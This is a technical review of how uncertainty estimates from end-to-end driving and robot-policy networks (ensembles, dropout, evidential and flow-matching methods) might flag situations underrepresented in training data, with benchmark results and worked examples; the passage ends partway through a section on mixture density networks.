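# Detecting Underrepresented Driving Situations with Uncertainty from End-to-End Networks

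## End-to-end driving, rare situations and what uncertainty means

An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a driving command or a path for the car to follow. Its developers train it as a whole, mostly on recordings of human driving. The traditional alternative uses separate modules to detect other road users, predict their movements and plan around them, and engineers decide what information passes between modules.

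A network that learns from recorded drives depends on what the recordings contain, and no fleet has recorded everything that happens on roads. For many such networks, researchers can calculate how uncertain an output is. If this uncertainty rises in situations that the training data hardly contained, a car could use it to slow down or call for a human driver, and developers could use it to decide what to record next. Whether it does rise has to be tested, and the result depends heavily on which uncertainty one measures and what one counts as a rare situation.

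### Learning to drive by imitation

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small neural network, steered a car on public roads. The usual modern reference point is PilotNet, a network from the chip maker Nvidia, originally called DAVE-2. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, put three cameras behind a car's windscreen and recorded video together with the driver's steering, collecting about 72 hours by March 2016. In training, the network received a single image and returned the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero for straight ahead, negative for left and positive for right. A standard procedure adjusted the network's roughly 250,000 parameters to reduce the average squared difference between this number and the human driver's. Nobody labelled the lane markings or the edges of the road. On a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey,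 the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the general recipe as

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

Here oᵢ is one of N recorded observations, yᵢ is what the expert driver did, π_θ is the network with parameters θ, and L measures how far the network's output is from the expert's action. Every observation has equal weight, so a situation that fills one frame in a million gets a millionth of the total weight. The network can get that situation badly wrong with almost no effect on its training score.

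Careful human drivers rarely drift towards the verge, so their recordings rarely show how to steer back. If the network lets the car drift slightly, the camera captures views that the recordings did not contain, so the network steers worse and the car drifts further. Bojarski and colleagues countered this by adding artificially shifted and rotated images to the training data, each labelled with the steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. At a fork, if half the recorded drivers went left and half went right from the same view, the answer with the smallest squared error is the average, which points between the two roads. Later networks therefore take a navigation command such as "left" as an extra input, a method called conditional imitation learning.

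The field has since moved from predicting single steering angles to planning paths, as Guan, Liu and colleagues describe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Most current systems are planners, which output the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Many contain recognisable parts for detection or mapping, but Guan and colleagues still count them as end-to-end because training couples those parts to serve the final plan. Some planners score a large set of candidate trajectories and take the best, as the one in *SparseDriveV2* (2026) does. Others generate a trajectory directly. Vision-language-action models start from a large model pretrained on images and text, and output the driving action as a sequence of tokens, sometimes after written reasoning. Imitation is still the basis of training for nearly all of these systems, though Yang and colleagues document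 growing use of a second stage that trains on rewards, preferences between trajectories, or corrections from a stronger "teacher" system.

It is harder to establish how much of this carries passengers today, because companies describe their systems only in outline. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), which Srikanth Thirumalai published for the robotaxi company in August, reports a move from many specialised modules to a few large learned models, but argues against a pure end-to-end network that goes from raw pixels straight to steering. Engineers can hardly trace how such a network reaches a decision, which risks "black box failures". Waymo has therefore added a separate onboard validation layer, itself a learned system, which checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and stops any that violates them or risks a collision.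 Waymo is defending its own design, so this is not a neutral verdict on pure end-to-end driving. As Waymo describes it, the layer checks plans, so it would not necessarily reveal that a scene was missing from the training data if the plan was lawful and physically possible.

### Three meanings of "edge case"

The industry calls almost any awkward situation an edge case. The phrase runs together three properties.

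A situation can be rare on the road, such as Waymo's example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. It can also be rare in the training data, which depends on where someone drove, with which sensors, and which recordings they kept. Or it can be hard for a particular model, even if it involves only common things like trucks and bright skies. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) describes the fatal crash of May 2016 in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from a bright sky.

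A situation can have one of these properties without the others. To train PilotNet to follow lanes, Bojarski and colleagues kept only the footage in which the driver stayed in a lane, and discarded lane changes and turns. The training set therefore contained no turns, although almost every car journey includes one. A hot-air balloon drifting over a motorway is rare on any road and in any dataset, but it requires no change in driving.

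Even careful collections of rare driving situations mix different meanings of "rare". *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) presents a thousand recorded scenarios around road closures, accidents, construction zones, night, bad weather and overtaking above 100 km/h. Night driving is not rare on the road, but the paper compares its scenarios with existing datasets such as the widely used public dataset nuScenes, where driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres. The same scenes were also much harder for some models than for others. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end planner from 2023, ended up on average 10.9 metres from the reference trajectories, while the vision-language-action model Alpamayo 2 ended up only 2.5 metres away. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to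 such scenes, but one of the four they tested, AutoVLA, did worse than UniAD, at 22 metres. The models also came from different teams with different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Michelmore and colleagues give the standard example of what a useful uncertainty signal would do. A network trained only on highway images will still return a steering angle when shown a dirt track, because it has no other output. A second output should mark that angle as unreliable. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of training data, and enough recordings of dirt tracks would reduce it.

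Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself. For example, a car ahead that slows down before a junction without signalling may turn, or it may pull over and park. A thousand more recordings of the same view would improve the estimated probability of each outcome, but they would not reveal what this driver is about to do. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric also depends on the network's inputs. At the fork described above, the spread between left and right is aleatoric for a network that receives only the image, but it disappears once the network also receives the navigation command.

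For a steering angle y and an observation o, probability theory separates the two:

Var(y | o) = E_θ[Var(y | o, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | o, θ])

Here θ ranges over all the parameter settings that fit the training data well. The first term is the average of the variances that these networks predict, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of the networks' mean predictions, and represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks each give even odds to steering 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right. The total variance is 100, all from the first term. If instead one network is certain of 10 degrees left and the other of 10 degrees right, the total is still 100, but all from the second term. Someone who measures only the total therefore cannot distinguish a junction with two reasonable exits from a scene that the training data never covered.

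Researchers have been testing the hypothesis that high epistemic uncertainty points to gaps in the training data. Networks that fit the data must give nearly the same answer where data are plentiful, but they can disagree where data are thin, so epistemic uncertainty should rise there. Michelmore and colleagues state that for networks with certain common building blocks, uncertainty increases as the input moves away from the training data. They cite earlier work by Alex Kendall and Roberto Cipolla, in which a network that located a car from a photograph grew steadily more uncertain with distance from its training set.

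That is encouraging, but locating a photograph is a different task from driving, and the inference can fail in both directions. Networks with the same design and training data may all extrapolate in the same wrong way, so their agreement can produce a low score for a scene that none of them has any basis for judging. A high score may have causes other than missing data, especially if the estimate includes some aleatoric uncertainty. If a network trained without any footage of tunnels still drives through them well, low uncertainty would correctly reflect its driving but hide the gap from someone trying to list what the dataset lacks. The hypothesis concerns only the second meaning of edge case, so a situation that is rare on the road but that engineers have simulated ten thousand times for training should produce a low score.

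A vision-language-action model's written reasoning also cannot simply replace a measurement of uncertainty. Wagner and colleagues compared the actions described in such text with the trajectories the models then produced, and found that the two disagreed in 50 to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. Doubt or confidence expressed in the text may therefore have little to do with the trajectory the model produces.

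Michelmore and colleagues already named both uses of an uncertainty score, warning during a drive and searching through recorded drives. For a warning, the score has to be computed from the sensor data received so far, early enough for a person or system to act. PilotNet processed 30 images a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each, including the uncertainty estimate. Every false alarm may cause needless braking or a needless handover. A search can run overnight on large computers, and it only has to rank the more interesting scenes near the top. A person can then look through the first few hundred and discard the dull ones in minutes. However, the search misses underrepresented situations that get low scores, so they stay out of the next training set as well, and it cannot find situations the fleet never recorded.

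### How researchers test such signals

To test whether uncertainty identified bad steering, Michelmore and colleagues drew the network's predicted angle on 200 random test images and labelled each one by hand as safe or unsafe. They then varied the alarm threshold and plotted the share of unsafe images caught against the share of safe images wrongly flagged. Researchers usually summarize such a curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, an unsafe image) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two unsafe images score 0.9 and 0.4 and three safe ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsafe image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83.

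AUROC does not change with the proportion of positives, so it does not show how many alarms would be false in traffic where failures are very rare. It also depends on what the experimenter counted as positive, which may be a crash, a large steering error or a kind of weather missing from training. These are different meanings of "edge case", so two detectors with an AUROC of 0.9 may be good at detecting unrelated things.

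Driving tests are either open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded sensor data and an evaluator scores its output, but the output does not affect later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the plan and the next input depends on the result, so errors can build up. Most closed-loop tests take place in simulators, and CARLA is the standard simulator in research. The Bench2Drive benchmark runs on CARLA and has 220 short routes through 44 kinds of interactive scenario. Its Driving Score multiplies the share of a route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Experimenters can use CARLA to stage situations that would be too dangerous on a real street, but its computer graphics differ visibly from camera images. This is a particular problem for work on uncertainty, because everything in CARLA differs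 from the training data of a network trained on real footage.

NAVSIM, a benchmark that Daniel Dauner and colleagues introduced in *NAVSIM* (2024), takes a middle course with about 120 hours of real urban driving. The planner receives the sensor data up to one moment and commits itself to a four-second trajectory. A simple vehicle model then follows that trajectory on a map while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score:

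PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC falls to 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user (0.5 if the object was static), and DAC falls to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The rest of the score is a weighted average of progress along the route (EP), a safe time margin to other vehicles (TTC) and comfort (C). A plan with no violations and a progress score of 0.8 gets 11/12, or about 0.92, but it would score 0 if it caused a collision with a cyclist. *S2Planner* (2026) stresses that the evaluator does not query the planner again during the four seconds, so PDMS provides little evidence about longer driving among people who react.

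Most recorded driving is very easy. On the unfiltered data, a rule that holds speed and heading constant scored 79%, against 91% for the human drivers. Dauner and colleagues removed the scenes in which that rule scored above 80% and those in which the human scored below 80%, which often had faulty annotations. On the remaining scenes, the rule dropped to 22% and the humans rose to 95%. The filtering also left fewer scenes of waiting and fast straight driving, which are both very common on real roads, and it may have removed some scenes that people drove badly because they were difficult. Planners have since nearly matched the human score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6% for its DrivoR planner with additional simulated training data.

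*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduces the second version of the benchmark. Its score, the Extended PDMS (EPDMS), adds measures of driving direction, traffic light compliance, lane keeping and a further aspect of comfort. It also waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. A second stage tests the planner again on artificial images from positions near where the human driver ended up. Positions closer to the planner's own endpoint count for more, and the final score is the product of the scores from both stages. Some papers, including *SparseDriveV2*, define EPDMS without the second stage. Neither stage's score can exceed 1, so the two-stage score for a scene is never higher than its first-stage score, and EPDMS results with and without the second stage are not comparable.

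Two studies tested whether these scores predict closed-loop driving. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that their two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, against 70% for a single stage. However, those planners used perfect maps and object positions instead of camera images. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published PDMS results with Bench2Drive scores for sensor-based planners. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. Distance from the human trajectory, the older open-loop measure, showed no significant relation to closed-loop scores.

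The 0.90 correlation is based on only eight planners, and three of the 28 pairs are ordered differently in the two rankings. SafeDrive came third on PDMS but fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overcautious driving that Bench2Drive penalises and NAVSIM hardly does. The collision term is the one we would most like to rely on for rare failures, but it correlated at only 0.45 on its own because nearly all the planners scored above 98 on it. These studies also compare planners' average scores, whereas an uncertainty detector has to pick out individual scenes. A benchmark can rank planners correctly even if a low score in a given scene doesn't mean that the car would have crashed there.

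## Disagreement between networks that fit the same data

One can score a scene by giving it to several networks that fit the training data equally well and measuring how far apart their steering angles are. This spread estimates the epistemic term of the variance formula. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the networks, because training even one large network takes a lot of computation.

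### Why equally good networks differ

Imagine a tiny network that receives the curvature x of the road and returns a steering angle. All the recorded roads had curvatures between −1 and 1, and the drivers always steered 2x degrees. The function

f(x) = 2x + c · max(0, x − 1)

fits these recordings perfectly whatever c is, because the last part is zero for every x up to 1. On a sharper bend with x = 3 it returns 6 + 2c. Three networks with c = −2, 0 and 1 therefore steer 2, 6 and 8 degrees there, although no test on the recorded roads could tell them apart.

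The standard building block of real networks is a unit like max(0, x − 1), which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. If a unit outputs zero on every training image, the weight on its output does not affect the training error, so training leaves that weight at its random starting value. A second training run starts from a different random value, so the two networks can give different answers when a new scene activates the unit.

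The three networks need not disagree, however. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, which would pull c to zero in all three. All three would then steer 6 degrees at x = 3, whether or not that keeps the car on the road. Networks with different weights can also compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, describe epistemic uncertainty as mainly uncertainty about which of the many functions that fit the data is correct. They also cite evidence that separately trained networks often converge to similar functions, which makes their spread too small.

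Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to each weight setting θ, given the training data D:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ)

A setting gets a high probability if it fits the data well and was plausible before anyone saw the data. The exact calculation requires an integral over all possible settings. Nobody can compute this integral for a real network, so researchers approximate it with a limited number of networks.

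### Dropout, ensembles and variational networks

Dropout was originally a training technique that sets a random selection of units to zero at each step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on approximates the Bayesian calculation. In Monte Carlo dropout, the same image goes through the network T times, each time with a different random selection of units set to zero. The average of the T outputs is the prediction, and their variance measures the disagreement.

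Developers train and store only one network, but each image requires T passes, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. Michelmore and colleagues used 128 passes in 2018, while *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses five. The size of the spread depends on the share of units that the software drops as well as on the data. The method suits only networks trained with dropout. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give this as a reason why one cannot simply apply it to many large pretrained models.

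For a deep ensemble, developers train M networks separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights and usually with the data in a different order. At test time, every network processes the image once, and the disagreement is the variance of the M outputs. This method does not depend on a dropout rate, but it needs M times as much training, storage and computation as a single network.

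A variational Bayesian network stores a mean and a width for every weight instead of a single number. Together these define a distribution q(θ), and training minimises

−E_q[log p(D | θ)] + KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The expectation measures how badly networks drawn from q fit the recordings. The KL term measures how far q has moved from p(θ), the distribution the developers assumed beforehand. A weight like c, which the recordings do not constrain, therefore keeps its wide starting distribution. At test time the software draws T complete sets of weights, runs the image through each, and computes the variance as before. This takes T passes and roughly twice the storage of one network. The common version treats all weights as independent, and Keller and colleagues note that it can underestimate the variance between separate regions of data. A network trained on city streets and motorways might then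 give too low an uncertainty on the country roads in between.

### Five steering angles

To estimate aleatoric uncertainty as well, developers can give each network a second output, a variance σ² around its predicted angle μ. Training then minimises

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where y is the human driver's angle. A small σ² makes every error expensive, and a large one costs something by itself. The best value is the average squared error in scenes of that kind. For M networks, the total in the variance formula becomes

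(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

Suppose that five networks each predict a variance of 0.25 and return these angles, in degrees:

| Scene | Predicted angles | Mean of predicted variances | Variance of predicted means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar road | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.254 |
| Unfamiliar, networks disagree | −4, 0, 1, 3, 5 | 0.25 | 9.2 | 9.45 |
| Unfamiliar, networks agree | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.254 |

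In the second scene, the mean angle is 1 degree and the squared distances from it are 25, 1, 0, 4 and 16, which average 9.2. The disagreement is 2,300 times as large as on the familiar road, so almost any alarm threshold would separate the two scenes.

The third scene could be a construction site where temporary yellow lines lead left across the old white ones. If the training data contained no temporary lines, all five networks may follow the white lines, as they did on every other road. If the correct angle is −6 degrees, each network is about 8 degrees off, yet the numbers are identical to those for the familiar road. Fifty more networks with the same design and data would probably follow the white lines too. The predicted variance does not protect against this error either, because it is also learned and, like the steering angle, is only an extrapolation in such a scene.

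With a small ensemble, the disagreement can also depend heavily on which networks the developers happen to train. In the second scene, it would have been 0.25 if they had trained only the networks that returned 0 and 1, and 20.25 if they had trained only the two that returned −4 and 5. Several of the recent methods for large models use only two networks.

### The first tests on steering networks

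Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, applied Monte Carlo dropout to a network much like PilotNet. They trained it on more than seven hours of driving in a Toyota Prius, on varied roads and in varied weather. The network's early layers produce feature maps, which are grids that record where a pattern appears in the image. Neighbouring values in a map are similar, so dropping one removes little information. The researchers therefore dropped whole maps at random, which they call spatial dropout. The network ran in real time on the car's computer.

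The variance was higher on tighter turns, which also had the least training data. Amini and colleagues took this as evidence that uncertainty grows when there is less data. But tight turns also need larger steering values. Dropout removes some of the contributions that add up to the output, and when those contributions are larger, the output fluctuates more, even where data are plentiful. A fairer test would compare turns that are equally tight but differ in how many recordings they have.

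To compare spatial with ordinary dropout, they divided the prediction error by the variance, which gives a high value when a network is wrong and reports little uncertainty. Spatial dropout scored 1.74 and ordinary dropout 2.67. This measure also favours a network that reports a large variance everywhere, so the lower value does not prove that the variance was high in the right places. They proposed to share control of the car according to

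u = (1 − σ) · u_network + σ · u_human

where σ is the variance multiplied by an adjustable constant. If σ is 0.25, the network's command is 4 degrees and the human's is 8, the car steers 5.

In their 2018 study, Michelmore and colleagues asked whether uncertainty could predict crashes in a simulator made by the online school Udacity. They trained two versions of PilotNet on 24,496 images. One returned a steering angle, and its uncertainty score was the variance over 128 dropout passes. The other sorted the angle into 200 classes, each a quarter of a degree wide, and returned a probability for each class. For classes, the counterpart of the variance of the means is mutual information:

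I = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. If every pass gives left and right even odds, the average prediction and each single prediction have an entropy of one bit, so I = 0. If half the passes give left a probability of 1 and the other half give right a probability of 1, the average prediction still has an entropy of one bit but each single prediction has an entropy of zero, so I = 1 bit.

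On 200 hand-labelled images, variance detected unsafe steering angles with an AUROC of 0.64, and mutual information with an AUROC of 0.77. The two scores came from different networks with different errors, so the gap may not be due to the measure alone. At the threshold Michelmore and colleagues chose, mutual information flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones. Mutual information peaked between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before the first five crashes. Three seconds ahead, a threshold flagged 73% of crashes and 28% of normal moments. The simulator delivered about six images a second, so if 28% of all normal images were flagged, the driver would get about 100 false alarms a minute.

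The car drove at about 15 miles an hour and crashed up to once or twice a lap. Most of its training images came from the same simulator, and the experiment did not deliberately leave out any kind of situation. It therefore tested whether uncertainty correlates with bad steering, but could not show whether uncertainty reveals gaps in the training data.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) compared dropout and variational networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in CARLA. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo builds a long chain of weight settings that gradually comes to follow the Bayesian distribution. It makes no assumption about the shape of that distribution, but it is slow. The paper applied each of the three methods only to the last few layers and kept the image-processing layers fixed. All the training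 data showed clear weather at noon.

The statistical guarantee concerns how many simulated drives one needs. To estimate a probability to within θ, with at most a chance γ of a larger error, it is enough to run

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

drives. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is 738. The same formula tells the software how many networks to draw when it estimates what share of them would steer close to the chosen command. The guarantee covers sampling error within the simulated scenario, so it gives no assurance about roads or traffic that the scenario does not contain.

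In one experiment the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle, in conditions unlike its training data. Without an alarm it collided in every run. With software that slowed or stopped the car when uncertainty was high, it stayed safe in about 90% of runs, and it never stopped unnecessarily on the familiar road. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers set the thresholds after watching uncertainty spike in simulated approaches to the obstacle, which they could not do for a new kind of obstacle.

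A second experiment on a roundabout varied the weather. Averaged over all weather conditions, the variational network stayed within the safe area in 91% of runs, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network in 77% and the dropout network in 58%. Without rain, the dropout network reached 87%. Rain was missing from the training data and caused the dropout network to fail badly, so an uncertainty score should reveal this kind of gap. But the percentages measure how safely each network drove, not whether the dropout network's uncertainty rose in the rain.

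### Evidential regression and its critics

Evidential regression tries to obtain both kinds of uncertainty from one pass through one network, which would suit a car with little time and computing power. The network returns four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances of the steering angle. The best guess is γ. The numbers ν and α work like counts of imaginary earlier observations, and β sets the scale of the variance. For α above 1,

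aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

A higher ν means more supporting evidence and therefore less epistemic uncertainty. Training favours outputs that give the human driver's angle a high probability, and usually penalises outputs that indicate a lot of evidence when the prediction is wrong.

ν and β affect the probability of a steering angle only through β(1 + ν)/ν. When α is 3, setting ν = 1 and β = 1 makes the aleatoric and epistemic variances both 0.5, while setting ν = 1/9 and β = 0.2 makes them 0.1 and 0.9. Each steering angle has the same probability under both settings, so recorded data cannot distinguish them. How the total variance splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts therefore depends on the penalty, whose strength a developer chose by hand.

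Even with a better penalty, a single network does not show what other functions that fit the data would predict. In an unfamiliar scene, the network extrapolates ν, which need not fall. Keller and colleagues object to entropy and confidence scores from one model for the same reason. They note that such scores may happen to correlate with gaps in the data, but by design cannot capture uncertainty about the function that produced them. In its review of related work, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) classifies an evidence-based method for token-generating models as mainly measuring aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* mentions that evidential methods could reduce computation, but its experiments use dropout.

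### Large pretrained models, tested on robot arms

The models that Römer and colleagues studied have between 550 million and 6 billion parameters, and training several of them from scratch would be too expensive. Recent work therefore starts from one pretrained model and builds variants of it, or estimates how much such variants would differ. Almost all the experiments involve robot arms moving objects such as bowls and cups, often in a simulator called LIBERO. Römer, Lee, Keller, Saavedra-Ruiz and their colleagues, whose methods are described below, did not test them on driving.

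Many of these models use flow matching. They start from random numbers and change them in about ten small steps, following a velocity that the network computes at each step, until the numbers form a sequence of movements. Diffusion planners for cars work similarly. Different starting numbers can lead to different, equally valid movements, so the spread between repeated runs of one network mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. To measure epistemic uncertainty, one runs different networks from the same starting numbers.

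Römer and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice on differently shuffled data. One network generates a movement, and at each intermediate step s both networks compute a velocity for the same point. The score adds up the squared differences between the velocities v₁ and v₂, each with a weight:

Σ (s / (1 − s)) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

The networks then swap roles, and the score is the average of the two results. The weight is 1 halfway through and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement counts for more when the movement is nearly complete. Römer and colleagues derived the score from the KL divergence between the two networks' distributions of movements, so it compares the whole distributions and not just one movement from each.

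With a threshold set using successful attempts, the score detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the best competing method and 50% for guessing. On the real robot arm, two networks reached 73% and added 89 milliseconds to each decision, while four reached 78% and added 251 milliseconds. A version that needs less computation randomly changes the weights of one network instead of fine-tuning a second. It reached 68% and added 29 milliseconds, which would still use nearly all of the 33 milliseconds PilotNet had for each image.

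Lee and Har extended the idea of random weight changes. Their method creates four altered copies of a model by adding a small random matrix to some of its weight matrices, then measures the variance of the movements that the original and the copies produce. In simulated tests with moved or altered objects and changed surroundings, it detected failures with an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for repeated runs of the unaltered model. On a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and was then given a black one, the method reached 0.862, while a detector that only measured how unfamiliar the input was reached 0.948.

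Random changes may not produce networks that fit the training data, and their strength affects the result considerably. Lee and Har used a strength of 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real robot, where a strength of 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.40, worse than guessing. They chose 0.1 using 20 successful and ten failed attempts. A car maker doing the same would need recorded failures, and the best strength for those might not suit new kinds of failure.

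Testers can also alter the input, for example by changing an image's brightness or cropping it, and measure how much the output varies. This works with almost any network, but it measures sensitivity only to the chosen changes. A network's output could stay nearly the same at every brightness even if its training data included nothing relevant to the scene.

A third approach draws the variants from a Laplace approximation. After training, the software measures how steeply the training error rises as each weight moves away from its trained value. Weights that can move with little effect on the error, like c in the tiny network, get a wide range. For large models, this is usually done only for the last layer. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies an error in how an existing method, BayesDiff, carries this uncertainty through the steps of a flow model.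 BayesDiff in effect draws new weights at every step. Suppose a wrong weight adds an error with variance v to the velocity. If the same weights are used at every step, the finished movement also has variance v. If new weights are drawn at each of 100 steps, the errors mostly cancel and the variance falls to v/100. The reported uncertainty therefore shrinks toward zero as the number of steps increases.

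In simulated robot tasks, BayesDiff recovered only 6 to 23% of the variance that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues obtained by running 6,000 sampled networks. Their corrected method came within 0.2% of that variance. This shows that the calculation is accurate, but the 6,000 networks differed only in their last layers. The uncertainty scores barely changed when the researchers made the robot's instructions vaguer, though they should have risen. The earlier layers may discard details that are irrelevant to the usual movements, so the last layer never receives them. Most scores rose once the researchers also gave the last layer the model's representations of the images and instructions. The early layers of Michelmore's 2019 networks could likewise have discarded whatever made a scene unusual.

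Every method that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues timed needed at least half a second per decision on a powerful graphics processor. A car at 100 km/h covers 14 metres in half a second. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a signal that takes much less computation, the curvature of the path along which a network turns random numbers into a movement. When the next action is clear, the path is almost straight. The signal needs only one run, but it comes from a single network, so it can at best be an indirect sign of how other networks would behave.

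Keller and colleagues avoid altered networks altogether. They compare the model's internal representation z of a new scene with its representations Z of the training scenes. Their score is the variance, at z, of all the smooth functions that remain possible once the values at the training scenes are fixed:

u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

The kernel k measures the similarity between two scenes, from 1 for identical scenes to nearly 0 for very different ones. K contains the similarities among the training scenes, and λ is a small constant. With one training scene and λ close to zero, the formula becomes 1 − k², which is 0 for an identical scene, 0.75 for a scene with similarity 0.5, and almost 1 for a very different scene. Scoring 500 starting scenes took 0.8 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 38.8 minutes for the two-network score of Römer and colleagues.

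Both scores ranked ten robot tasks well by how often the model failed at them, with rank correlations of 0.77 for the new score and 0.75 for the two-network score. Keller and colleagues also tried simply counting the training demonstrations for each task, which reached 0.82. Seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations at the start of the experiment, so a score could do well just by recognising those seven. Within a task, where the count is useless, the two-network score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the best of Keller and colleagues' own scores reached 0.61. Chance played a large part in whether an attempt succeeded, which limits what any score could achieve. The result still suggests that disagreement is better at finding a category missing from the data than at finding the difficult cases within a familiar category. In driving, disagreement could reveal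 that a dataset has no roundabouts but, if the dataset does include them, fail to identify the particular roundabout where the car will fail.

### Recent work on driving

Epistemic estimates of this kind are less common in recent driving systems. Robust imitative planning used an ensemble to detect departures from the training data, but *Mimir* (2025), a paper on an end-to-end driving planner, argues that training several models makes deployment much more expensive. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls current end-to-end planners "uncertainty-blind". Its camera-based planner adds an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to a map of where the car can drive, which helps with poorly visible scenes but isn't designed to find gaps in the training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* estimates epistemic uncertainty with dropout, but only to generate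 rewards during training, and the finished driving policies run without it.

*Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (Thuremella, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines three existing models instead of training new ones. The models differ in design and have from 1.5 million to 60 million parameters each. They predict the paths of vehicles but do not plan a path for the car itself. On nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two datasets of real driving, a weighted average of their predictions was about 10% more accurate than the best single model.

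Thuremella and colleagues also compared the 10% of examples on which each model made its largest errors. Only 15 to 18% of these examples were common to all three models, and about a third of each model's set appeared in neither of the other two sets. Models that fail on different examples are more likely to disagree in a scene like the construction site, where five copies of one design might all follow the white lines.

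The score they derive from this disagreement has a flaw, however. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the three predicted positions, the ensemble's confidence is

1 / (1 + det Σ)

The determinant is zero when the three predicted positions lie on a straight line. If the three models predict that a car will be 10, 20 and 30 metres further along a straight lane, they disagree by up to 20 metres, but the formula still returns full confidence. The sum of the variances in the two directions would reflect that disagreement.

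## Spread among the trajectories one planner considers

Many planners produce more than one answer from a single network. Some predict a probability for every steering angle, some score thousands of candidate trajectories, and others generate a different trajectory from each set of random starting numbers. Measuring the spread among these answers takes little extra computation, because the network processes the camera images only once. Engineers could therefore use the spread as a warning signal without training a second network.

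However, all the trajectories come from the same parameters. If training went well, their spread matches how much human drivers differed in similar scenes, but training does not force the spread to increase in situations with little data.

### Several steering angles from one network

A mixture density network describes the possible steering angles as a weighted sum of K bell curves:

p(y | x) = Σ πₖ(x) · N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ²(x))

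For an image x, the network returns the weight πₖ, the centre μₖ and the variance σₖ² of each curve. At a fork, it can put one curve on each road instead of averaging the two.

Choi, Lee and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, split the variance of such a mixture into two parts:

Var(y | x) = Σ πₖσₖ² + Σ πₖ(μₖ − μ̄)²

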